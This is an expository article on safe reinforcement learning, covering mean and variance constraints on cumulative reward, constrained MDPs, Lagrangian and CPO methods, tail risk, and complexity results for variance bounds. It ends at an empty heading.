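# Bounding the mean and variance of cumulative reward in safe reinforcement learning

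## What does it mean to bound the mean and variance of an agent's cumulative reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm or risk, which may apply while the agent learns, after it is deployed, or both. Some of these limits apply to the mean and variance of the agent's cumulative reward, which is the total it earns over a run. The mean is the average total over many runs, and the variance measures how widely the totals spread around that average.

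The idea came from finance, where Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that an investor making a single choice of portfolio weigh the mean of its return against the variance. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, trace its extension to sequential decisions. Sobel analysed the variance of discounted rewards in 1982, and Filar and colleagues added a penalty for variability in 1989. In 1994, Sobel and Chung each separately looked for the policy with the least variance among those whose mean reward stays above a given value.

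### The agent and its cumulative reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Petrik's summer school lecture *Safe RL* (2023) uses a farm with a pest problem as an example. The state includes the pest population and the weather, the action is how much of which pesticide to spray, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide.

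A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. It may fix one action for each state or give probabilities for several, and some policies also use the history of the run. The cumulative reward, or return, of one run is

W = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 10 add up to 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. For tasks with a fixed number of steps γ can be 1, and W is then a plain sum.

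Running the same policy twice from the same state can give two different values of W, because chance enters the transitions, the rewards and sometimes the policy itself. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, put it, W becomes a well-defined random variable once the policy and the starting state are fixed. Its mean and variance are

J(π) = E[W]

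V(π) = E[(W − J(π))²] = E[W²] − J(π)²

where E stands for the expected value. The term E[W²] is the second moment.

Suppose a one-step task has two actions. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. A policy that always picks a has a mean and variance of 0, while one that always picks b has a mean of 1 and a second moment of (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so its variance is 2 − 1² = 1.

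Over several steps, V measures the spread of the total reward, not of each reward. Suppose the agent takes action b twice, with independent coin flips and no discounting. The variances add, and the total has mean 2 and variance 2. If instead a first reward of 0 is always followed by 2, and a first reward of 2 by 0, each reward still has variance 1, but the total is always 2 and V is zero.

### What the mean leaves out

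Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises J and ignores V. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be a "treacherous" basis for decisions. García and Fernández (2015) retell his example in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has three states and two policies, π and μ. Policy π has a mean return of 311 + 2γ, but a run can return as little as 44 + 2γ. Policy μ has a mean return of 310 + 2γ and never returns less than that. With γ = 0.9, the means are 312.8 for π and 311.8 for μ, and the worst outcomes are 45.8 and 311.8. An agent that maximises the mean picks π, which returns 1 more than μ on average but can return 266 less.

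The mean reward of μ equals its minimum, so its reward cannot vary and V(μ) is zero. V(π) depends on how often the bad outcome occurs. If it occurs in one run in a hundred, each bad run lies 267 below the mean, and the other ninety-nine must average about 2.7 above it to balance. V(π) is then at least 720, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27. Any cap on variance below 720 would therefore exclude π and leave μ, whose mean reward is one unit lower.

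Petrik makes the same point with three farming policies that all have a mean seasonal profit of $1,000 but very different spreads. If one failed crop would ruin a farmer, that farmer has a strong reason to prefer one policy over another, even though their means are equal.

### Three ways to state the problem

There are three standard ways to bring J and V together:

- Maximise J(π) subject to V(π) ≤ v. The designer sets a cap v on the variance and asks for the best mean beneath it.
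- Minimise V(π) subject to J(π) ≥ λ. The designer sets a floor λ under the mean and asks for the steadiest policy above it.
- Maximise J(π) − kV(π). The designer sets no limit on either number, only a weight k, at zero or above, that states how much mean one unit of variance is worth.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis motivate a variance cap with the example of a manufacturer who mainly wants to deposit as much material as possible on a surface, but also wants the finished components to be similar. Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, instead minimised variance with the mean fixed at a value the designer chooses. Most earlier work had considered only policies with the highest attainable mean. Xia and Yu study the weighted form, which other authors call a variance penalty.

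Mannor and Tsitsiklis centre their analysis on a yes-or-no question: given λ and v, is there a policy with J ≥ λ and V ≤ v? Problems with a variance cap or a mean floor both reduce to this question. If no single reward exceeds K in size and a run has T steps, the mean must lie between −KT and KT. We can find the best mean under a variance cap by checking whether a policy with V ≤ v can achieve a mean of at least the midpoint of that range, discarding the half that the answer rules out, and repeating. The same search over v finds the smallest variance for a given mean floor.

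The penalty can give different answers, as the one-step task with actions a and b shows. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a task with the same means and variances to prove that randomising can help. Under a cap of V ≤ 1/2, an agent that cannot randomise must pick a, for a mean of zero. If it can pick b with probability p, its mean is p, its second moment is 2p and its variance is 2p − p². The cap allows p up to about 0.29, which raises the highest possible mean from zero to about 0.29. With a floor of J ≥ 1/2 instead, the lowest possible variance is 0.75, at p = 1/2.

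Under the penalty, the score for the same choice is p − k(2p − p²), which is highest at p = 1 when k is below 1 and at p = 0 when k is above 1. At k = 1 those two values tie, and everything between them scores worse, so no value of k selects p = 0.29. This agrees with a general result of Xia and Yu, who prove that for tasks of fixed length the penalised problem always has an optimal policy without randomisation, provided the policy may use the history of the run. A designer who needs the best mean under a fixed cap therefore cannot count on reaching it by tuning k.

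The penalty has the practical advantage that some policy always achieves the best weighted score or comes arbitrarily close to it, whereas a cap or a floor can be impossible to meet. But k is hard to choose. Variance is in squared units, so if a designer doubles every reward, J doubles and V quadruples, and k must halve to keep the agent's preferences the same. A cap v would have to quadruple. García and Fernández count the choice of threshold among the main drawbacks of constraints too, since a poor choice makes them too permissive or too restrictive.

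### Limits on reward and limits on cost

So far, a single signal, the reward, has represented everything that matters, but much of safe reinforcement learning uses two. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses reward to measure how well the agent does its task and a separate cost to measure safety. Costs add up over a run as rewards do, but with their own discount factor, and the cumulative cost has its own mean and variance. The mean cumulative reward must be at least some limit, whereas the mean cumulative cost must be at most some limit. Variance has an upper limit in both cases.

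The difference matters because, with a single signal, good work can offset harm. Suppose a courier robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and a penalty of 50 for each collision. A hasty policy averages twenty deliveries and one collision per shift, for a mean reward of 150. A careful policy makes twelve deliveries without collisions, for a mean reward of 120. Both meet a minimum mean reward of 100, and the hasty policy scores higher. Limiting the mean cost to 0.1 collisions per shift rules out the hasty policy. Raising the collision penalty above 80 would also make the careful policy win, but the designer would first have to find that threshold, which depends on the available policies. Tangri and Calliess give this difficulty as a reason for hard constraints, since tuning a penalty inside the reward may take too many resources and fixing it in advance may produce unsafe policies.

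The same holds for variance. The robot's reward varies with the number of orders, which is harmless, as well as with collisions, and a cap on reward variance restricts both. It also restricts unusually good shifts as much as unusually bad ones. A cap on the variance of cost restricts only the variation due to collisions.

### Where these problems sit among safety criteria

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores, for example by giving it a teacher's demonstrations. Limits on mean and variance belong to the first group, which they sort into four families: worst-case, risk-sensitive, constrained and other.

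A worst-case criterion maximises the lowest return a policy can produce. Heger proposed this remedy and devised an algorithm, Q̂-learning, to find such a policy. In his example, it would choose μ. The criterion does not use J, V or the probability of the worst case, so a disaster that may never happen can determine the whole policy. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tried Q̂-learning in 2003 on a simulated walk near a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

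Risk-sensitive criteria combine return and risk in one score with an adjustable weight. One example is J − kV. Another is exponential utility, in which the agent maximises (1/β) log E[exp(βW)]. When β is close to zero, this equals J + (β/2)V plus much smaller terms, so a slightly negative β works almost like a variance penalty with k = −β/2.

Constrained criteria maximise the expected return over a restricted set of policies. The restrictions García and Fernández describe include the cap V ≤ v and the floor J ≥ λ. They consider the floor suitable when the designer already has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploration without letting the mean drop below a safety margin. Minimising V subject to such a floor fits the family only loosely, because they define constrained criteria as always maximising the return. The "other" family collects measures from financial engineering,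 including value-at-risk, the loss that outcomes exceed with at most a chosen probability.

Kushwaha and colleagues repeat this classification and add that constrained criteria have since become the most common approach. These criteria usually set an upper limit on the mean of a cumulative cost, not on variance, in a formulation called a constrained MDP.

### Chance and ignorance

The definitions of J and V above assume that the transition probabilities are known, so the only uncertainty left is inherent (aleatory), like that of a fair die. A real agent also faces uncertainty about the model (epistemic), because it does not know exactly which environment it is in. On Petrik's farm, the weather is inherent uncertainty, and how the pests respond to a pesticide is uncertainty about the model.

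Variance from weather and variance from ignorance behave differently. Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, a spraying policy earns 10 a season on average if the pests are susceptible and loses 10 if they are resistant. The farmer thinks both are equally likely, and weather adds a variance of 9 either way. The farmer's overall variance for the coming season is then 109, with 9 from the weather and 100 from not knowing whether the pests are resistant. A few seasons of observation can remove most of the 100 but none of the 9. Until then, the farmer's uncertainty about the pests doesn't average out over repeated seasons, because resistant pests are resistant every year. The policy would meet a cap of V ≤ 20 under a model that assumes susceptible pests, because that model leaves out the larger source of variance.

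Other criteria directly address uncertainty about the environment. A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a collection of plausible sets, and the agent maximises its mean return under the worst of them. García and Fernández also describe a less strict version, in which the mean return itself is uncertain and must reach a minimum with at least a chosen probability.

Exploration exposes an agent to both kinds of uncertainty. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists variance penalties and other risk-sensitive criteria under safe exploration because they prevent rare catastrophes better than expected total reward does, and because designers cannot hard-code a defence against every failure of an agent that runs, for example, a power grid. *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) also lists them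 under safe exploration, as a way to limit serious downsides. But *Concrete Problems* attributes the danger of exploration to actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well, and a cap on V computed from a faulty model gives little protection against those actions.

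## What does a limit on the mean guarantee, and how is it enforced?

A constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, is an MDP with one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

where D(π) is the mean cumulative cost of policy π and d is the limit. A policy that meets the limit is feasible. Feasibility is a property of the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, so a feasible policy can still have single runs that cost far more than d.

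### Solving a known problem exactly

If the states and actions are finite and the designer knows the transition probabilities, standard software can find the best feasible policy. The method describes a policy by its state-action frequencies, which measure how often the agent takes each action in each state. Later steps count for less, as they do in the return:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s, a at step 0) + γP(s, a at step 1) + γ²P(s, a at step 2) + …]

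The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that the mean cumulative reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

J(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

D(π) has the same form, with the cost c(s, a) in place of the reward r(s, a). Both are linear in x because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. D(π) therefore depends on how often collisions happen, but not on whether two of them fall in the same run.

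Only some sets of numbers are possible frequencies. The agent can be in a state only if the run starts there or an earlier step leads there, so every state s′ must satisfy

Σ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where ρ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The sum on the left runs over actions, and the one on the right over all states and actions. These equations are linear, and so is the cost limit. Maximising a linear quantity under linear limits is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent in state s picks action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s. This policy ignores the history of the run, so under a mean constraint the agent gains nothing by remembering it. Variance does depend on which rewards occur together in a run, and a linear program for it needs states that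 also record the reward so far.

The linear program assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor. According to Szepesvári, Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that even deciding whether a feasible policy exists is NP-hard when there are many constraints, each with its own discount factor. This means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In the courier robot example, suppose collisions now count only as cost. On each shift the robot can be hasty, with a mean reward of 200 and one collision on average, or careful, with a mean reward of 120 and no collisions. The limit on mean cost is 0.1 collisions per shift. If the robot is hasty with probability x, its mean reward is 120 + 80x and its mean cost is x. The best choice is x = 0.1, which gives a mean reward of 128. Without randomising, the robot would have to be careful on every shift,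 with a mean reward of 120.

With one constraint, mixing two deterministic policies is generally enough to achieve the optimum. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes an algorithm for finding optimal policies in which the number of constraints, not the length of the run, limits how often the agent must randomise.

However, Szepesvári points out that randomising raises questions of accountability. The courier's owner might struggle to explain to an injured pedestrian why the robot chose "hasty" at random. But forbidding randomisation can greatly reduce the reward, and it also makes the problem harder. Checking whether a feasible policy exists among those that don't randomise is NP-hard, even when reward and cost share a discount factor.

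### Putting a price on cost

A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, and it may face too many states to list. Lagrangian methods replace the limit with a price q per unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier. While q is fixed, the agent maximises

J(π) − q(D(π) − d)

which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − qc. The algorithm then adjusts the price:

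new q = max(0, q + α(D(π) − d))

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this close fit with ordinary reward maximisation as a reason why limits on expected cumulative cost are so popular.

For the courier, the right price is 80. Hasty and careful shifts then both score 128, which is also the mean reward of the best mixed policy. *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves that such agreement holds under suitable conditions: the linear program and its dual, a second program that searches over prices, have the same optimal value. But knowing the price isn't enough to find the policy, because at 80 every mixture scores 128, including the one that is always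 hasty. At a slightly lower price the robot should always be hasty, and at a slightly higher price it should always be careful.

An agent that always takes the better-scoring action therefore never settles on one action. Suppose q starts at 0, α is 10 and the robot is careful when the scores tie. The robot is hasty for the first nine rounds, which breaks the limit, and q rises by 9 a round to 81. After two careful rounds q is 79, and from then on the robot is hasty in one round out of every ten. It averages exactly 0.1 collisions per shift over those later rounds. But whenever training stops, the latest policy is either hasty, with ten times the permitted collisions, or careful, with less reward than the best mixture.

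Szepesvári saw similar swings when he simulated a task with one state and two actions. The policy kept jumping between its extremes when the Lagrange multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, and it converged when the policy was the slower of the two, though he found the oscillations along the way worrying. He adds that nearly all papers with two speeds make the multiplier the slower one, which he argues cannot work when the best policy must randomise. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, cite proofs that learning with a slower multiplier does converge under certain assumptions, but they note that many policies may break the limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

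Stooke and colleagues treat the oscillation as a control problem. The standard update is a form of integral control: it adds up past violations, so the Lagrange multiplier reacts late and keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit. They added one term proportional to the current excess and another based on how fast the excess is changing, as in a PID controller. This damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations on a simulated four-legged robot. The benefit may not be general, since *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, but tests it only in simulation.

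### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm, CPO, designed to keep every policy during training within the limit or close to it, not just the final one. CPO changes the policy in small steps and recomputes the weight on the constraint (the Lagrange multiplier) from scratch at each step.

The difficulty is to judge whether a candidate policy π′ meets the limit without running it. CPO estimates the candidate's mean cost from runs of the current policy π:

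D(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here A(s, a), the cost advantage, is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with following π there. The expectation uses the candidate's actions but the states that π visits. This stand-in for the true cost, called a surrogate, is accurate only while the two policies visit similar states. CPO therefore searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current ones by at most δ on average, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Within that region, CPO maximises a similar surrogate for reward while keeping the surrogate cost at or below d.

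Since the surrogate is inexact, the new policy can still break the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the excess:

D(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.07. Tangri and Calliess, whose algorithm Canary extends CPO to the variance of cost, add that the bound also leaves out the error from estimating advantages and costs from a limited number of runs.

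CPO's practical algorithm makes further approximations. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. In most of their tests, Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

The experiments with CPO used simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe region, and robots that collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit in every task. A Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but was unreliable during training. With a four-legged "ant" robot, its cost spiked after about 350 updates, when the ant learned to run. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on the penalty's weight. With a weight of 1 the ant's costs were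 huge, and with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

Later comparisons favoured Lagrangian methods. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, ranks Lagrangian methods first for safety. CPO and its relatives kept more of the reward but were less safe, particularly on complex robots. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods had become dominant among safe reinforcement learning algorithms that don't build a model of their environment.

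### The Lyapunov method

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) turns the limit d on a run's mean cumulative cost into a condition on each state. The method assigns every state an allowance L for the expected cost still to come. The allowance at the start is at most d, and in every state the immediate cost plus the expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Any policy that satisfies this condition in every state has a mean cumulative cost of at most d. Engineers use functions like L, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that systems are stable.

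The method starts from a policy that already meets the limit and divides the unused budget among the steps. For example, if the starting policy has a mean cost of 3 against a limit of 5, and a run lasts 20 steps on average, an even split adds 0.1 to each step's allowance. The agent then looks for a better policy within the allowances, recomputes them and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if one policy meets the limit, the next does too, provided the calculations are accurate. The proof doesn't ensure that the agent reaches the best policy. That requires further conditions, including a starting policy close enough to the best one, which is hard to check in advance.

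In tests on a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles and a known model, the main algorithm met the limit at every obstacle density, while the Lagrangian method began to break it as obstacles became more common. The guarantee no longer strictly applied when neural networks learned the task from a randomised starting policy, but once the algorithms found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe.

### Guarantees during training and after it

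Wachi and colleagues compare algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training, only after convergence, or not at all. Their table includes 18 algorithms that limit expected cumulative cost while learning by direct interaction. Of these, 12 guarantee safety at neither stage, including CPO, the PID method and the most widely used Lagrangian algorithms. Five guarantee it only after convergence, and one, DOPE, guarantees it at both stages. Chow and colleagues, however, describe CPO's policies as safe during training. CPO's proved bound falls between these two descriptions, because it limits the size of a violation but doesn't rule one out.

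*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the stronger guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries during training meets the expected-cost limit. The paper also makes clear that a single run can still cost more than d.

### What the average can hide

A policy with an expected cost of 1 may incur a cost of 1 in every run, or a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and 0 in the rest. Both policies meet a limit of 1 on the mean, but the variance of the cost is 0 for the first and 99 for the second. A Lagrangian method penalizes both equally, because its multiplier depends only on the difference between the mean cost and the limit.

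To measure how much this matters in practice, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per run, then ran each finished policy 100 times. In the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on the mean, so much of the problem was poor enforcement. Only CPO on the easiest task met the limit, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Its return was also only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms. Each result rests on at most four training runs, but the gaps are large.

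Averages can also hide differences between situations. In an example from Szepesvári, only the first step counts, and the mean of a safety score must be at least zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay, for no reward and a score of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a score of −1. An agent that starts on the right always gets a reward of 1 and a score of 1. If every run starts on the left, the agent can't ever move without breaking the limit. If a fifth of runs start on the right, an agent that starts on the left can move up to a quarter of the time. Moving is no safer than before, but the positive scores from runs that start on the right offset the negative ones.

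Recent papers raise this objection in practical settings. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) warns that a planner can meet a limit on average violations by having none in easy scenarios and many in a hard one. With a 5% limit, the planner could violate the constraint every time in a scenario that makes up one mission in twenty. The paper proposes a separate limit for each scenario. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) argues for limits that apply again partway through a run, for example when a robot reaches a crowded area. The expected collision risk can be low at the start of the day and still be high once the robot is in the crowd.

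A policy can also stay within its expected cumulative cost budget and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The paper therefore proposes checking each action against a threshold based on the remaining budget. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost in a run instead of the total.

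Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) also criticize this approach in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, because the agent gets less and less information about how to avoid violations as they become rare. They add that the expected cost doesn't directly show whether the current action is leading towards a state from which a violation is unavoidable.

### Choosing what counts as cost

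A designer can close some of these gaps by defining the cost differently. If a run has a cost of 1 when anything goes wrong and 0 otherwise, the mean cost is the probability of failure. But this cost arrives only once per run, which makes learning slow. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assigns a cost to every step. In a run of 100 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 0.9999 and each safe one −0.0001, and the mean total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most 1%.

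Limiting the mean requires extra caution. A policy that has ten unsafe steps in one run out of 200 and none in the others fails with a probability of only 0.5%. But its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, five times the limit, so the constraint excludes it.

A limit on the mean suits harms that add up and that good runs can offset, such as wear on a robot's joints. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of limit for drones. A limit on battery reserve may apply to the whole mission, while collision avoidance applies in every state. For harms that must never happen, Wachi and colleagues describe constraints that hold with probability 1, either on the total cost of a run or at every step. These constraints usually achieve more safety than limits on expected cost, but they lead to lower reward.

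## Why is variance harder to bound than the mean, and what can still be computed?

A linear program can find the best policy under a mean constraint because the mean is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Variance isn't such a sum. The trouble comes from one term in its formula, the squared mean:

V = E[W²] − (E[W])²

E[W] and E[W²] are both averages over the possible runs, weighted by each run's probability, so both are linear in those probabilities. The variance, E[W²] − (E[W])², is not linear because it includes the square of an average. This squared term also prevents the agent from finding the best plan by working backwards from the last step, which is how many algorithms solve an MDP.

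### Mixing policies adds variance

Suppose an agent tosses a biased coin before each run, then follows policy π₁ with probability p and policy π₂ otherwise. Its mean is the weighted average of the two policies' means, and its second moment is the weighted average of their second moments. Its variance has an extra term, as Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, show:

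V = pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(J₁ − J₂)²

If π₁ always earns 0 and π₂ always earns 10, neither has any variance, but an agent that uses each of them half the time has a variance of 25.

Finding a low-variance policy is therefore much harder than calculating the variance of a given one. Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, derived formulas for the variance of a discounted return, but discussed the obstacles to using them to maximise the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that these formulas are quadratic in the transition probabilities and don't lead to a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve may not be the best one overall.

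### Why planning backwards fails

By Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the agent reaches. A program can therefore find the best action in each state for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start, storing one value for each state and step. This works for the mean because reward already earned adds the same amount to the expected total of every remaining option.

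*Variance strikes back* (2025) explains that the principle fails when an objective contains a nonlinear function of an expectation. The mean of W is the average of what the mean will be after the first step. Variance has a second part:

V = (average variance after the first step) + (variance of the mean after the first step)

The second part depends on how the agent's prospects after a lucky start compare with those after an unlucky one, so the best action after one start depends on what the agent would have done after the other.

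A two-stage task from Mannor and Tsitsiklis makes this concrete. At the start, the agent can end the run with nothing, or play. If it plays, it receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves to a second state. There it can take another reward of 1, with no risk, or decline it. These are the options without randomising:

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
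| Play, never take the second reward | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Play, take it only after a first reward of 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Play, take it only after a first reward of 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Play, always take it | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If the variance must be zero, the highest possible mean is 1, and the agent can reach it only by declining an available unit of reward after a lucky start. Always taking that unit raises the mean to 1.5 and the variance to 0.25.

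From the second state alone, taking the reward looks better than declining it, because taking it yields 1 for certain and declining yields 0 for certain, so taking it has a higher mean and the same variance. An agent that replanned there would take the reward and break the limit that its original plan met. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Equilibrium for regular-singular control under mean-variance criterion* (2026) describes one approach from finance, which treats the decision maker at successive times as separate players in a game.

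### What the policy has to remember

The agent gains nothing from memory under a mean constraint, but under a variance constraint in the two-stage task it needs to remember its first reward. If it can use only the time and the current state, its second reward is unrelated to its first, so the two variances add. The total then has some variance unless the agent always ends the run at once. With a variance cap of zero it must do so, and its mean is 0 instead of the 1 it could get with memory.

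The remedy is an augmented state, which consists of the ordinary state and the reward accumulated so far. In the two-stage task, the second state becomes two augmented states, one with an accumulated reward of 0 and one with 1, and the policy can choose a different action in each.

Randomising can help too. In the earlier one-step task, with a variance cap of 1/2, the agent can pick the risky action b over the safe action a with a probability of up to 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that an agent without a source of random numbers can use its own history as one. Suppose that before choosing between a and b, the agent passes through one of two states at random, and that neither affects any reward. A deterministic policy that uses only the time and the augmented state must make the same choice after both states. A policy that remembers which state the agent passed through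 can pick b only after the less likely one. If that state comes up less than 29% of the time, the policy meets the cap and still has a positive mean.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that policies based only on the time, the augmented state and a random number can achieve every combination of mean and variance that any policy can. An agent that can randomise therefore gains nothing from remembering the rest of its history. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, show that an agent may need both memory and randomisation to keep the mean and variance of its long-run average reward per step within given limits.

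### How hard the problem is

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy with J ≥ λ and V ≤ v exists. They turn subset sum, a known hard problem, into an MDP. In the version they use, the task is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. For example, 3, 5 and 8 can be split this way because 3 + 5 = 8, but 4, 5 and 11 cannot.

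In the corresponding MDP, half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent visits one state for each number on the list and chooses whether to gain or lose that number. The variance is zero only if every run has the same total. Since half the runs total 0, the agent's gains and losses must cancel in the rest, which is possible only if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether zero variance is achievable would therefore solve subset sum quickly.

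The proof sets no effective limit on the mean, so the variance limit alone makes the problem hard. The result holds for policies that use the augmented state and for those that use the full history, with or without randomisation. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

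However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers are large. Sixty numbers allow about 10¹⁸ combinations of gains and losses, but if none exceeds 100, every total lies between −6,000 and 6,000. A program can quickly list the totals reachable after each number.

This shortcut fails for policies that use only the time and the current state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for these policies, with or without randomising, which means that it stays hard even when all the numbers are small. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements of the form "x₂ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₅ is true" can all be true together.

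The MDP for this proof has a state for each statement and a state for each variable. After the start, the run either ends with a total of 0 or moves to a randomly chosen statement, where the agent picks one of the three parts. It earns 1 if that part requires its variable to be true and −1 if it requires the variable to be false. The agent then moves to that variable's state and chooses a final reward of 1 or −1. Since some runs total 0, the variance is zero only if the second reward always cancels the first. The agent can't remember which statement it came from, so it must make the same choice every time it reaches a given variable. Its choices therefore assign each variable a single value, and the rewards cancel in every run only if these values make all the statements true.

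This task would be trivial for an agent that remembered its first reward, because it could choose the opposite. Memory can therefore make a good policy easier to find as well as improve the achievable results. Mannor and Tsitsiklis conclude that there is no reason to pursue the restricted policies further.

Piribauer and colleagues later showed that variance penalties are hard to optimise too. They study tasks with no fixed length, in which the agent collects non-negative whole-number rewards until it reaches a goal. They prove that deciding whether J − kV can reach a given value is EXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it, even if P equals NP. If no state can occur twice in a run, the problem is still PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP.

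Their proof resembles the one for subset sum. It starts from the problem of deciding whether a policy can make the accumulated cost exactly T in every run, which *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) had shown to be hard. In the new task, half of the runs end immediately with a reward of T, and the others follow the original problem. If k is large enough, the penalised score can reach T only if some policy also earns exactly T in all the other runs.

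Piribauer and colleagues also give an algorithm for the best penalised policy, though its memory use can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It relies on their proof that an optimal policy must minimise its expected further reward once the accumulated reward passes a certain level, so the policy only has to track the reward up to that level. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, call minimising further reward undesirable, because risk aversion should prevent very low totals without discouraging further gains in good runs.

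How hard it is to bound variance depends on which quantity's variance is being bounded. For the long-run average reward per step, Brázdil and colleagues can determine in polynomial time whether a policy achieves a given mean with zero variance. The NP-hardness proofs for cumulative reward use this same zero-variance case.

### Working with the second moment instead

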